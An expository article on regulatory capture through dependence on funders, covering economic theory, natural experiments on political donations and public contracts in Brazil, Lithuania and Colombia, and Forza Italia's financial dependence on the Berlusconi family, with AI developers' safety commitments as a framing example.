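# Regulatory capture through dependence on investors and government contracts

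## What capture through dependence means

Regulatory capture occurs when a private interest steers a rule, or its enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. The usual example is a public agency that comes to serve the industry it oversees. But organisations also set rules for themselves, and outsiders can steer those too. Political parties have rules about whose money they accept, inspection firms have standards for passing a factory, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish safety commitments, promises about what they will test, withhold, restrict or stop. Much of the regulation of AI takes the form of such voluntary commitments. An outside interest captures self-regulation when it steers these commitments away from their public purpose.

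An organisation can be captured through money. If it relies on a few large donors, investors or customers, it has a reason to keep them content, and one of its own rules may displease them. A *patron* is a funder whose money the organisation could not quickly replace. The *dependence share* is the fraction of income, capital or essential supply that comes from one source. Many organisations have patrons and still keep their rules, so the link between dependence and capture needs explaining.

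### Stigler and the public regulator

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler asked which industries get help from the state, and in what form. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though readers have associated it with him ever since. Unlike a company, the state can coerce, and Stigler listed four uses of that power that an industry might want: a cash subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and price fixing.

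A cash subsidy is often less attractive to an industry than it looks. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though by Stigler's figures $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He explained that the industry chose quotas because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining.

Democracies put up with this because voters decide rarely and on everything at once, and someone who loses a few dollars to a quota gains nothing by studying it. Producers are fewer and have far more at stake. According to a 2021 retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that compact groups organise more successfully than scattered ones. The organised industry then offers a political party the votes and resources it needs in exchange for its help. The resources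 can be campaign contributions, a businessman's time at the head of a fund-raising committee, or jobs for party workers. A representative who turns down ten large industries will find them working to elect "a more complaisant successor".

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He compared the limits with how many trucks farmers owned, how long the average rail haul was (trucks competed less on long hauls), and how many of the state's roads had a good surface. For four-wheel trucks, all three were related to the limits in the way he expected and together accounted for about half the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for about a quarter. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave weaker results.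 More than half the coefficients were not significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust. Even the truck result shows only that rules matched interests, and provides little evidence of how those interests influenced the rules.

Sam Peltzman, another economist of regulation, has since offered a less absolute version. He points out in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) that rules that make drugs or banks safer may do good on balance and still favour large firms that can afford to comply. So we can't tell whom a rule serves just from the fact that an incumbent gains from it.

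Stigler's advice to reformers has held up better. Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated the railways, for favouring them. Stigler thought this made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners would change nothing. To get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than serving the railways.

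### Rules an organisation sets for itself

That account can apply to private rule-makers as well as public agencies. It requires a rule with some purpose beyond the rule-maker's own gain, an outsider whom the rule inconveniences, and something the rule-maker needs from that outsider. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* describes theorists who broaden the definition of corruption in a similar way. They replace "public office" with "institutional office", count agents outside the institution among the private interests, and take "abuse" to mean practices that undermine the institution's basic functions or values.

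A private rule-maker is easier to capture in one respect. Stigler observed that politics limits what an industry can extract from the state: small firms get more than their market share would give them, official procedure is slow and costly, and powerful outsiders get a say in the decision. A company revising its own policy may face none of these limits. Unless its charter or a contract provides otherwise, it can change the text without a hearing or a vote. But a patron has less to gain from capturing a company, because a company cannot shut the patron's rivals out of a market by decree. When a safety commitment is captured, the patron usually gains relief from a restriction.

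AI regulators can also depend on companies for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which warns lawmakers against regulating technology in haste, names three conditions that favour the capture of public regulators: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the dominant companies for it, and those companies have their own interests. Outsiders who want to check whether a developer has kept its promises face a similar information gap.

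Judging whether a rule has moved away from the public interest also requires some account of what that interest is. For public agencies, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking to the statutes that the legislature passed and the courts upheld. A company has no such statute. The nearest substitutes are its published commitments and, if it is a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose), the purpose in its charter. Both are weaker standards because the company wrote them itself, possibly with its patrons in mind.

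A company that loosens a promise only because it wants more profit is following its own interest and has not been captured. This may be just as bad for the public, but the remedy would be different.

### Resource dependence

The general theory of how funders gain power over organisations comes from management research. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) describes an organisation's surroundings as a set of other organisations that control things it needs. It uses the sociologist Richard Emerson's definition of power, in which A has power over B, and B depends on A, to the extent that A controls resources that B values and cannot get elsewhere.

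Dependence can be mutual. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies from Fisher Body because no one else could supply them in volume, while Fisher needed General Motors as its main buyer. We therefore can't tell from a large dependence share alone which side has more power, because the funder may also depend on the recipient.

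Pfeffer and Salancik's book contains two studies of firms' dependence on government money. In one, Israeli managers said how much return they would give up to invest in a development area that the government had created. The larger the share of a firm's sales that went to the government, the more return its managers would give up. The other looked at American defence contractors and the law on affirmative action for women. Contractors that depended more on the government gave more positive replies to women seeking jobs. These are correlations, and they concern stated willingness and answers to applicants, which commit a firm to less than investing or hiring would. They do show firms going along with a large customer's wishes in matters that had little to do with the goods they sold. In both studies the government wanted firms to support a public policy, so dependence can move firms towards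 public goals as well as away from them.

*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) reviewed 1,772 articles that cited the book and found that most cited it in passing. Only 88 tested its arguments, and they broadly supported its predictions about how organisations manage dependence, though the results for boards of directors were equivocal. Davis and Cobb are more critical of the original evidence, because much of it compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. For instance, the book reported that how much competitors shared directors varied with the concentration of the industry, although American law had banned the practice since 1914. The industry categories were so broad that paint makers and drug makers counted as competitors.

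An organisation usually depends on several others that want different things, and satisfying one limits what it can do for the rest. This may be the most useful part of the theory for questions of capture, though Wry and colleagues think researchers have mostly neglected it. A company with three large funders who disagree about a rule may have more freedom than a company with one, even if outsiders supply all the money in both cases. Pfeffer and Salancik also described how managers facing conflicting demands restrict information, hide controversial actions or blame them on others. For example, a company can keep a safety commitment on its website while changing the practice behind it.

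### Dependence corruption

In *Institutional Corruptions*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2013) explains how funders can influence an institution without bribing anyone in it. He imagines Lesterland, a country much like the United States in which about 0.05% of the people are called Lester. Only Lesters vote in the first of its two elections, everyone votes in the second, and a candidate must do extremely well among the Lesters to have a chance in the second. Citizens still have the final say, but every candidate has a reason to discreetly please the Lesters first, and to avoid questioning the system that gives them their power or raising any other issue that might threaten them.

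Lessig claims that the United States is Lesterland, with campaign donors as the Lesters. In 2010, by his figures, 0.26% of Americans gave more than $200 to any congressional campaign, and 0.05% gave the maximum to any congressional candidate. Congress was meant, in the words of the Federalist Papers, to be "dependent upon the People alone". It now also depends on its funders, whose interests differ from the people's. Lessig calls this "dependence corruption". It is a property of the system, so one cannot find it by examining a single legislator, and even a legislator who behaves impeccably works within it.

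In Lessig's account, a dependence is a problem only when it conflicts with the intended one. An independent judiciary, for example, is one that depends on the law. His rough test for a conflict is whether any citizen could join the group whose favour is needed. He compares a union that turns out its members to vote for politicians who score 90% on its scorecard with a business association that sends campaign money to politicians who score 90% on its own. Every citizen has a vote, but most could never become large donors, so only the money creates a conflicting dependence.

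Dennis Thompson, the political theorist whose work Lessig builds on, objected that one usually can't call a dependence improper without knowing what procedures the institution needs to fulfil its purpose, and that identifying those procedures is the main task. Lessig replied that this step is sometimes unnecessary because the conflict is plain. He has a good case for Congress, because a founding text names its proper dependence. In lectures reported by University of Chicago Magazine, he extended his wider idea of institutional corruption to finance, the media and universities. Thompson's objection is stronger for companies, which are supposed to depend on investors and customers. To show that a company has a conflicting dependence, one must first establish that it also owes something to someone else, through a charter or a public promise, and what it owes.

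### Where the money comes from and how it acts

An organisation can receive money as gifts, investment or payment under a contract, and each gives the funder different options. A donor can stop giving at will but owns nothing. An investor usually cannot take back money already spent, but has leverage through any rights attached to its shares and through the next round of funding. A government customer pays on written terms and, unlike an ordinary customer, can also legislate, investigate and punish.

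The most obvious way for donors, investors and government customers to exert influence is to attach conditions to their money. A gift may be restricted to a particular purpose, an investment may carry obligations, and a government contract may include a clause that conflicts with the seller's usage restrictions (terms or policies that forbid certain uses of an AI model by any customer). These conditions are at least written down, though outsiders often cannot read them.

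Control rights are legal powers over an organisation, such as votes, board seats and vetoes. Conditions attached to money can also confer such powers, for instance a right to approve a change of policy. Davis and Cobb describe an organisation that invites a funder onto its board as "trading sovereignty for support". One of their examples is a startup that gives a venture capitalist a board seat. Their other example, a government contractor that recruits former senators and cabinet members as directors, is weaker, because these directors bring contacts and respectability but do not vote on the government's behalf.

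The threat to leave requires no legal right. Its strength depends on how fast the organisation could find other money and how much the patron would lose by leaving. An investor with a large stake in a company reduces the value of that stake when it withholds funds the company needs. A government that has built its operations around one supplier may need years to switch.

Patrons can also exert influence through the choice of personnel. In Stigler's account, an industry replaces a stubborn politician without changing the office. The process can be gentler inside firms. Pfeffer and Salancik predicted that the people best able to handle an organisation's most pressing outside dependence would gain power within it, and that boards would replace a chief executive with someone who could handle the current critical problem. If that problem is keeping one big customer, the people who get on with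 the customer gain power, and they then interpret rules whose wording has not changed.

The fifth way is anticipatory compliance, in which an organisation changes a rule, or never adopts it, because it expects a funder to object. Lesterland's politicians do this when they avoid awkward subjects. The files will contain no demand from the funder, and if the organisation never wrote the rule, there is no earlier version to compare. Anticipatory compliance also doesn't fit easily within the definition of capture, which requires some action by the interest that benefits. The label can apply if the funder has made its views known or has dropped another organisation over a similar rule, since both are actions. If the funder has only paid its bills and managers have guessed at what it wants, Lessig's "dependence corruption" is the more accurate term.

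### What a rule costs

A small calculation shows how dependence puts a price on a rule. Suppose a funder supplies a share *s* of an organisation's income and will leave with probability *p* if the organisation keeps the rule. Suppose also that the organisation could replace a fraction *r* of the lost money. The expected loss from keeping the rule, as a share of income, is

*s* × *p* × (1 − *r*)

With *s* = 0.4, *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, the rule costs 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15% of income. If the organisation could replace three quarters of the money, the cost would fall to 5%. If the funder supplied only a tenth of income and the other numbers kept their original values, the cost would be 3.75%.

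The 15% is an average of two possible outcomes, in which the organisation loses either 30% of its income or nothing. An organisation that could not survive a 30% loss will give up something worth more than 15% of its income to avoid the risk.

The formula also assumes that the funder will certainly stay if the organisation drops the rule. If the funder might leave anyway, with probability *q*, the cost of keeping the rule becomes *s* × (*p* − *q*) × (1 − *r*). With *q* = 0.2, it falls from 15% to 9%. The organisation may also face the conflicting demands that resource-dependence theory describes, because other customers may like the rule. If those customers supply 30% of income and would leave with probability 0.4 once the rule was dropped, and the organisation could again replace a quarter of the money, dropping the rule would cost 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 9%. Subtracting this from the original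 15% leaves a net cost of 6% for keeping the rule.

Nobody inside the organisation can observe *p*, so managers have to estimate it. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that managers systematically misjudge their surroundings because they interpret them through their own training and past experience. A patron who wants a rule gone doesn't need to threaten anything if a stray remark raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.5. With *s* and *r* as before, this raises the rule's expected cost from 3% of income to 15%.

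The formula omits control rights and harm done through third parties. An investor with enough votes can replace the directors and have the rule removed without withdrawing its money, so the company can lose the rule even when *p* is zero. For third-party harm, suppose a government contract provides 2% of a company's income. The formula puts the cost of losing it at no more than 2%. But if the government also presses its other contractors to stop buying from the company, and those contractors provide another 30%, the company stands to lose 32%.

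### Influence that is not capture

When a patron objects to a rule and the organisation changes it, the patron has exercised influence, which may be healthy. A large customer knows how a product behaves in daily use, and an investor has watched other companies make the same mistakes. If one of them argues that a testing requirement causes delay and catches no faults, and the test records confirm this, an organisation that drops the requirement has learned from the objection. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats industry participation as an important part of policy-making that can nonetheless lead to capture.

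Carpenter and the historian David Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, define capture as consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Applied to a self-regulating organisation, this means that a change to a rule must run against the rule's public purpose and that the patron must have brought the change about. An investor that makes its money conditional on stricter safety tests has the same leverage as one that wants the tests abolished, but if the stricter tests do serve safety, the result should not be called capture.

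Organisations also change policies for reasons unrelated to their funders, such as new evidence, a rival's progress or a change in the team responsible. A developer that loosens a commitment a month after signing a large contract might have planned the change for a year. Ideally, one would know what the organisation would have done had it not depended on the funder. A suspicious sequence of events does not show this, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that a plausible story of capture is far from proof.

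Persuasion and pressure are hard to separate in practice, partly because money brings access. Thompson observed that even lobbyists a politician does not depend on may get more access than other citizens, and so more chances to persuade. A patron can have the same advantage. Its arguments may all be sound, while people with equally sound arguments but no money never get a hearing. The rule may then drift towards the patron's interest even though no one has acted in bad faith or yielded to a threat.

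Capture also comes in degrees. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where regulation does the public net harm, from weak capture, where it serves the public less well than it could but still does some good. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. A safety commitment that a patron has weakened may still be worth having, if the developer keeps what remains.

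## Companies that fund parties and win public contracts: Brazil, Lithuania and Colombia

Researchers can more easily check whether politicians repay their funders with contracts than with laws. A law usually affects a whole industry, while a contract to resurface a road goes to one firm, and some governments publish both the payments a firm receives and the donations it makes. But counting the donors who win contracts doesn't show whether their donations helped them win. Large and well-run firms can afford to donate and would win work anyway, and firms like to support politicians who already want to spend money on what those firms sell. To isolate the effect of donations, researchers have used natural experiments, in which an election result or a legal rule happens to affect otherwise similar firms differently.

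### Brazil: narrow winners and narrow losers

Companies paid for much of Brazilian politics in the 2000s. In 2006, they gave 55% of the money raised by candidates for the lower house of Congress, according to *The Spoils of Victory* (Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson, 2014). A company could donate up to 2% of its yearly revenue. Candidates needed the money because they campaigned across a whole state, against members of their own party as well as other parties.

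Brazilian construction firms were already paying politicians for contracts before the country legalised corporate donations in 1993. In a scandal that year, one firm's internal documents specified kickbacks of up to 3% of a project's value for each member of the congressional budget committee who helped to get it approved. Legal donations gave firms a less risky way to make such payments.

The study relies on how Brazil fills its seats. Voters typically choose an individual candidate, but the seats go first to parties or coalitions according to their total votes, and then to the candidates on each list with the most personal votes. Every list that wins seats therefore has a last winner and, usually, a first loser. Candidates can't control their vote totals exactly, so when the two are close, which of them gets in is largely luck, and the firms that backed them should be alike on average.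 If the winner's donors later receive more government money than the loser's, the victory is the most likely reason. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. Researchers fit a curve to the outcomes on each side of a cutoff, here a margin of zero votes, and measure the jump between the two curves at the cutoff.

Boas and colleagues matched 7,375 firms that gave to 1,504 candidates in 2006 with the federal payments those firms received between January 2008 and September 2010. They left out 2007 because the previous Congress had written that year's budget. Before the election, donors to narrow winners and narrow losers had received similar amounts of government work.

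Donors as a whole did not reliably gain from backing a winner. But public-works firms, nearly all of them in construction, gained when they backed a winning candidate from Brazil's governing Workers' Party (PT). A narrow win brought each of these donors an extra 138,601 to 346,267 reais in contracts (about $74,000 to $185,000), or 14 to 39 times the average donation. Public-works firms that donated to the PT's coalition partners had no detectable gain.

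The range is wide because Boas and colleagues estimated the gain in three ways, on samples of only 45 to 112 PT candidates. The existence of a gain is better established than its size. The researchers also checked for jumps where there shouldn't be any, such as at a margin of 7,500 votes instead of zero, and found nothing significant.

A harder problem is that the design measures the effect of a victory, not of a donation. A builder who was an old friend of the candidate might have received the same contracts without donating, and Boas and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this. They did find that firms which had given only to other candidates saw no significant gain from a victory, so PT deputies were probably not helping builders in general. Donors do seem to have given candidates credit for their contracts. Among 223 candidates who ran again in 2010, those whose donors had gained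 more in contracts tended to receive a larger increase in corporate donations, although the correlation was weak (0.16).

Operation Car Wash, a corruption investigation that began in 2014, provided more direct evidence. According to The Brazilian Report (2018), it revealed that companies often paid bribes in the form of campaign donations in exchange for large contracts with state-owned companies. Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations in 2015. Lithuania had introduced a similar ban three years earlier.

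### Lithuania: donors before and after a ban

Lithuania's parliament voted on 6 December 2011 to ban donations by companies and other legal entities, and the ban took effect on 1 January 2012. Baltrunaite (2017), in *Political Contributions and Public Procurement*, compared firms that had donated with firms that had not, using about 250,000 public contracts from 2008 to 2013. Her difference-in-differences method allows one group to be better at winning contracts than the other, but assumes that the gap between them would have stayed the same without the ban.

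In the 40 months before the ban, donors won tenders more often than other bidders by a steady margin, which disappeared afterwards. Baltrunaite estimates that donors' chance of winning fell by five percentage points relative to non-donors. A change of government can't explain the timing, because the regular parliamentary elections were in October 2008 and October 2012.

Lithuania supervised its tenders strictly. In a typical one, any firm could submit a sealed bid, and officials opened all the bids together. Baltrunaite considered two ways in which an official could still help a donor. The first was to write the requirements so that only the donor could meet them. If officials had done this, donors would have won many tenders as the only bidder, and the ban should have reduced these wins. It had little effect on them. The complexity of the descriptions of tenders that donors won didn't change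 either.

The other was to tell the donor what its rivals were bidding, and the evidence fits this better. The fall in donors' success came from tenders with several bidders. Before the ban, donors more often won by a narrow margin, as a firm would if it knew the price it had to beat. After the ban, they lowered their prices by an estimated 24%. Baltrunaite never observed a leak, so this is an inference from the pattern of bids.

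She also roughly estimated the cost at almost 1% of Lithuania's GDP. Public procurement was about 14% of GDP, and former donors won 29% of the contracts, so if they had been charging 24% too much, the excess was 0.14 × 0.29 × 0.24 of GDP. Price growth also slowed for medicines and medical equipment, whose quality is fairly standard, which suggests that the lower prices didn't just reflect worse goods.

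The law banned corporate donations, halved the maximum individual donation and introduced state funding for parties. Private donations, almost all from firms, had provided an average of 43% of the income of the six largest parties in 2011, and in 2012 the state provided 66%. It is therefore unclear how well a ban would have worked if it had left the parties short of money. Firms might also have switched to secret payments. As evidence against this, Baltrunaite cites a survey in which the share of people who said they had paid a bribe fell from 34% in 2010 to 26% in 2012. This suggests that everyday bribery did not increase, but it is weak evidence on whether construction companies secretly paid parties.

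Firms rushed to make 158 donations in the few weeks between the vote and the ban. Those that donated for the first time that month gained no detectable advantage in later tenders, so a single last-minute donation didn't buy whatever regular donors had been getting.

### Colombia: how much depends on one donor

The Brazilian and Lithuanian results show that donors gained, but not whether they gained more when a politician relied on them more. Colombia's campaign rules allow a test of this because they change the share of a campaign's funding that one donor can provide.

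*Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz, 2021) describes an extreme case from the town of Amalfi. One donor gave $3,000, or 22% of the winning mayor's contributions, and then signed 86 contracts with the municipality, worth more than half a million dollars in total. Only five of the contracts went through a competitive tender.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers first compared donors to narrow winners and narrow losers, as Boas and colleagues had done in Brazil. A winner's donor received about three more contracts than a runner-up's donor. The researchers then compared towns just below and just above 25,000 registered voters, which are much the same except for their contribution limits. In Colombia the limit on a campaign's total contributions depends on the number of registered voters, and at 25,000 it jumps from 58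 to 110 million pesos (roughly $17,000 to $32,000). No individual may give more than 10% of this limit, according to the working paper behind the article (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz 2020), so the most one person can give rises from 5.8 to 11 million pesos.

Under the looser limit, the top donor's share of campaign revenue was 9.1 percentage points higher. Each of the winner's donors received about three more contracts than they would have under the tighter limit, and the value of cost overruns on donors' contracts was 214% higher. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of the dependence share.

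The working paper contains several checks on that interpretation. The extra money came from the largest donors, while the average contribution of the others barely changed. Towns on either side of the cutoff had equally competitive elections, and their mayors had similar ideologies, political experience and records of disciplinary sanctions. So the looser limit doesn't seem to have worked by bringing in more corrupt politicians. However, it raised both the total amount of money and the top donor's share, and the study can't fully separate the two. Campaigns in towns with the tighter limit might also have hidden more donations, though the researchers looked for signs of this and concluded that it didn't explain their results.

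Politicians may depend on contractors in particular. Holland and Freeman (2021) draw on interviews and other evidence from the Colombian cities of Barranquilla and Santa Marta to argue that infrastructure contractors are a critical source of campaign money, and that politicians must assign contracts to secure it. According to Rueda and Ruiz, donors to a winning candidate in Colombia are more likely to keep donating if they have received a municipal contract.

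Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño (2025), in *Pay-to-Play*, followed donors and non-donors through three election cycles and found that donors kept some of their advantage in winning contracts after the mayor they had supported left office. The researchers take this to mean that a donation buys lasting access to the procurement system. It could also mean that firms learn from their first few contracts how to win more, in which case the original favour would matter less each year.

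Colombian law already bars donors from a municipality's contracts if they gave more than 2% of the campaign's spending limit, but officials often ignore the rule. The same three researchers worked with campaign groups, journalists and the Inspector General's Office, which investigates public officials, to send warnings to randomly chosen newly elected mayors. Favouritism fell most among mayors who were told that the Inspector General would be following their donors' contracts and were given a list of those donors. This effect lasted at least nine months. Warnings that mentioned journalists, or campaign groups without a list, did not have a similar effect. Mayors apparently favoured donors knowingly and did so less when they thought they might be punished.

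### Why American studies find so little

Most research on money in politics concerns the United States, and much of it finds that donors get little or nothing in return. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) takes up a puzzle posed by the economist Gordon Tullock in 1972, which is why donations are so small if they buy policy. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement, or roughly $10,000 for every dollar they gave. If donations earned returns like that, every firm should have been donating as much as it could. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had no political action committee (PAC), the kind of fund through which company managers give to candidates, and only 4% of PAC contributions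 to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed nearly 40 papers on whether PAC money changes how members of Congress vote. In about three quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position. The researchers then examined votes from 1978 to 1994 that the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, considered important. Changes in donations made no detectable difference to how the same legislator voted over time. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved the voting score by more than 30 points out of 100.

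They suggest that most donors aren't trying to buy anything. Individuals gave about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that candidates, parties and groups raised for the 2000 elections, and the average gift was around $115. People give because they enjoy politics or because a friend asks them to. A politician who can raise money from so many people has little reason to please any one interest group. This makes *r*, the fraction of lost money that the recipient can replace, close to one in the formula for the cost of keeping a rule.

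Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) used share prices to test whether elected officials favour the firms that fund them. If investors expect such favours, a donor's shares should rise when its candidate wins. Their research brief for the Cato Institute covers nearly 19,000 elections and 3,000 firms over three decades. Shares in firms that had backed a narrow winner did no better than shares in firms that had backed a narrow loser. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a firm's value from the election of each additional official it had backed.

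The American study is weaker evidence against repayment than it sounds. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), the median firm in an earlier version of the study was worth about $1 billion and gave only $3,750 per election cycle. If such a firm received contracts worth 39 times its donations, the highest estimate for Brazil, they would total about $146,000, or 0.015% of the firm's value, and the profit would be smaller still. The study could only rule out gains about twenty times larger. It can exclude the possibility that the typical donation transforms a company's fortunes, but the study acknowledges that donating could still be worthwhile for the firm.

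Other studies of share prices have reached different results. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, looked at close special elections to Congress and found a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% of firm value between donors to the winners and donors to the losers. Special elections are few and unusual, so this may not hold for ordinary ones. *The Jeffords Effect* examined a senator's sudden departure from the Republican Party in 2001, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. It found that the resulting change in a firm's value was related to which party the firm had given money to, and how much. But firms may well donate to the party whose policies already suit them, and they would then lose value when that party lost power even if nobody had promised them anything. By contrast, *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* looked at rulings that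 affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate donations and found no apparent effect on the share prices of the firms concerned.

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Votes in Congress are public and matter to a legislator's party and constituents, while few voters know or care which firm repairs a road. Donors may also want something that wouldn't show up in votes or share prices, such as a meeting, and an experiment on access to Congress suggests that donors get meetings more easily. American law also bars federal contractors from donating in federal elections, which makes the simplest form of Brazil's exchange of donations for contracts illegal in the United States, though a contractor's PAC can still give.

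Officials' freedom in choosing a contractor probably explains more. In the Czech Republic, according to *Political donations and the allocation of public procurement contracts*, donors to a party that gained power won more public work, but only under less restrictive procedures. In Colombia, the looser contribution limit raised the value of donors' small contracts by about two thirds in the working paper, but its effect on the total value of their contracts was not statistically significant. A mayor needs to advertise these small contracts for only one day, and no committee evaluates the bids. *The Power of Money. The Consequences of Electing a Donor Funded Politician* describes the same preference for numerous small contracts and reports that donors' contracts cost twice as much as similar ones awarded to other firms.

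Lithuania doesn't fully fit this explanation, because its officials had little formal freedom and seem to have helped donors anyway. A sealed-bid auction takes the choice of winner away from an official, but the people who handle the bids can still help a donor. Procurement rules can therefore make favours harder without preventing them, and how much politicians still need donors' money also matters. Firms were a major source of party income in Lithuania before the ban, whereas a congressional candidate in the United States could raise three times as much from individuals as from PACs.

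### Contracts and party rules

These natural experiments provide good evidence that money influenced decisions about contracts. The evidence is strongest for Lithuania and Colombia, where the law directly changed donations. The Lithuanian case also looks like capture of a rule's enforcement, since sealed bids were still required but officials apparently gave donors the information that the requirement was meant to protect.

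The study designs are poorly suited to testing whether donors changed what the parties stood for. In Brazil, Boas and colleagues compared PT candidates who won with PT candidates who lost. If construction firms had persuaded the whole party to support more road building, both groups would have run on the same altered programme, and the comparison would have missed the change. The PT did move towards the political centre in those years, against resistance from some members, but we can't tell from this comparison whether donors had anything to do with it.

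The researchers also chose contracts partly because ideology matters less there. When a business donor supports a politician who votes for lower business taxes, it is hard to know whether the money changed the vote or the two simply agreed. There is no left-wing or right-wing position on which firm should repair a bridge, so the effect of money is easier to isolate. But this also means that the clearest evidence comes from decisions that hardly involve a party's principles. In Colombia, where voters could learn little from party labels, few donors supported more than one candidate, and most of those who did gave to different parties.

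A party can also repay a donor without changing its policies. A new programme needs the agreement of party members and attracts attention, while a contract may need only a mayor's signature. A donor who wants road contracts has no reason to ask the party to change its position on roads. Donors do have a reason to press for a change when the policy itself would cost them money, for example if a party proposes to ban corporate donations or open all contracts to competition, because a favour in a single tender would not be enough. Neither the Brazilian nor the Colombian comparison measured whether donors did so. Lithuania's parties voted to give up corporate money when firms were still one of their main sources of income, although the same law gave them public money in its place.

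## Parties that depend on one patron or on the state

A contractor who gives to a mayor usually wants a contract. When a whole party depends on one donor, that donor may also have a say in who leads it and what it stands for. Researchers have no natural experiment to test this, because no one can find two parties that differ only in whether they have a patron. The evidence comes from accounts, company filings and press reports, which are better at showing what power a funder held than whether the funder used it.

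### Forza Italia and the Berlusconi family

Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's largest private television group, launched Forza Italia in January 1994. Two months later it won more votes than any other party. He built it out of his own companies, and managers from Publitalia, which sold advertising on his channels, set up the organisation and helped to pick its candidates. *The business firm model of party organisation* (Hopkin and Paolucci, 1999) uses Forza Italia as a main example of a party run like a company. Because the party had no earlier period of independence to compare with its present, "capture" is an awkward word for its dependence on Berlusconi.

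Berlusconi also guaranteed the party's bank loans. The banks called in those guarantees in 2014 and 2015, and he paid them about €90 million, which made him the party's main creditor. He died in June 2023 and his heirs inherited the claim. According to Forza Italia's *Nota integrativa* (2026), the notes to its accounts, the party owed them €90,433,600 at the end of 2025, or 95% of all its debts. The heirs are creditors for this sum, though the press often calls them guarantors. The family still guarantees smaller sums. Berlusconi's five children have taken over a €3 million pledge behind the party's credit lines, and his brother Paolo has pledged another €4 million.

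The family also gives the party money. On 20 June 2025, the five children, Paolo Berlusconi and Silvio's last partner, Marta Fascina, each gave €100,000, the most that Italian law allows one person to give in a year (LaPresse, 2025). Domani's *A Tajani due milioni in tre anni* puts the family's donations since 2023 at €2 million or more. The €700,000 given in 2025 was a fifth of the party's gifts, though Il Post's *L’anomalia di Forza Italia comandata dai Berlusconi* (2026) describes it as over a fifth of the party's income. Forza Italia's annual management report, *Relazione dell’Amministratore Nazionale sulla gestione* (2026), lists operating income of €7.2 million, so the family's share was about 10%. Membership fees provided 38%, after rising by 62% in a year.

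The party depends on the family more than that measure suggests, because it owes the heirs more than twelve times its yearly income. The accounts list the debt as due within a year, and the party ended 2025 with €7,470 in cash and bank deposits. It also seems to pay the heirs little or no interest, since its financial charges for the year were only €205,328, most of it for banks. At the legal rate of 2%, interest on the debt would have cost about €1.8 million. If we count that as a gift, the family's share of the party's income rises from 10% to 28%.

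It is less clear that the heirs could use the debt as a threat. The party owns no property, so they would recover very little by demanding repayment, and they would wreck an organisation that carries their name. In January 2024, ANSA's *Berlusconi family wants to continue supporting FI* (2024) reported that the family meant to keep supporting the party and had never questioned the debt. If the family stopped giving, or withdrew its pledges when the credit lines came up for renewal, it would damage the party but lose much less itself.

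Antonio Tajani, Italy's foreign minister, has led Forza Italia since Silvio Berlusconi's death. By Il Post's account, he looked for large donors outside the Berlusconi family and introduced some internal democracy, while the family complained that he shared few decisions and surrounded himself with loyalists from Rome. On 10 April 2026, after the government lost a referendum on reforming the judiciary, Berlusconi's two eldest children, Marina and Pier Silvio, summoned Tajani to the Milan offices of Mediaset, the family's television company. Although neither of them holds party office, they discussed renewing the party with him for more than three hours. The chief executive of the family's holding company also attended.

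Tajani kept his job, and the family issued a note renewing its confidence in him, but Domani's *I Berlusconi benedicono Tajani, ma la sua leadership è “a tempo”* judged his leadership temporary. That spring the party's senators replaced their leader, Maurizio Gasparri, with Stefania Craxi. Népszava's *Silvio Berlusconi lánya lett a római kormány szürke eminenciása* reports that people close to Marina Berlusconi praised Craxi but said the senators had made the choice themselves, and Craxi also denied that Marina had made it. In September almost every member of parliament close to the family stayed away from Tajani's celebration of what would have been Silvio Berlusconi's ninetieth birthday, according to Merlo's *Gli amici di Marina B. disertano la festa del Cav* (2026).

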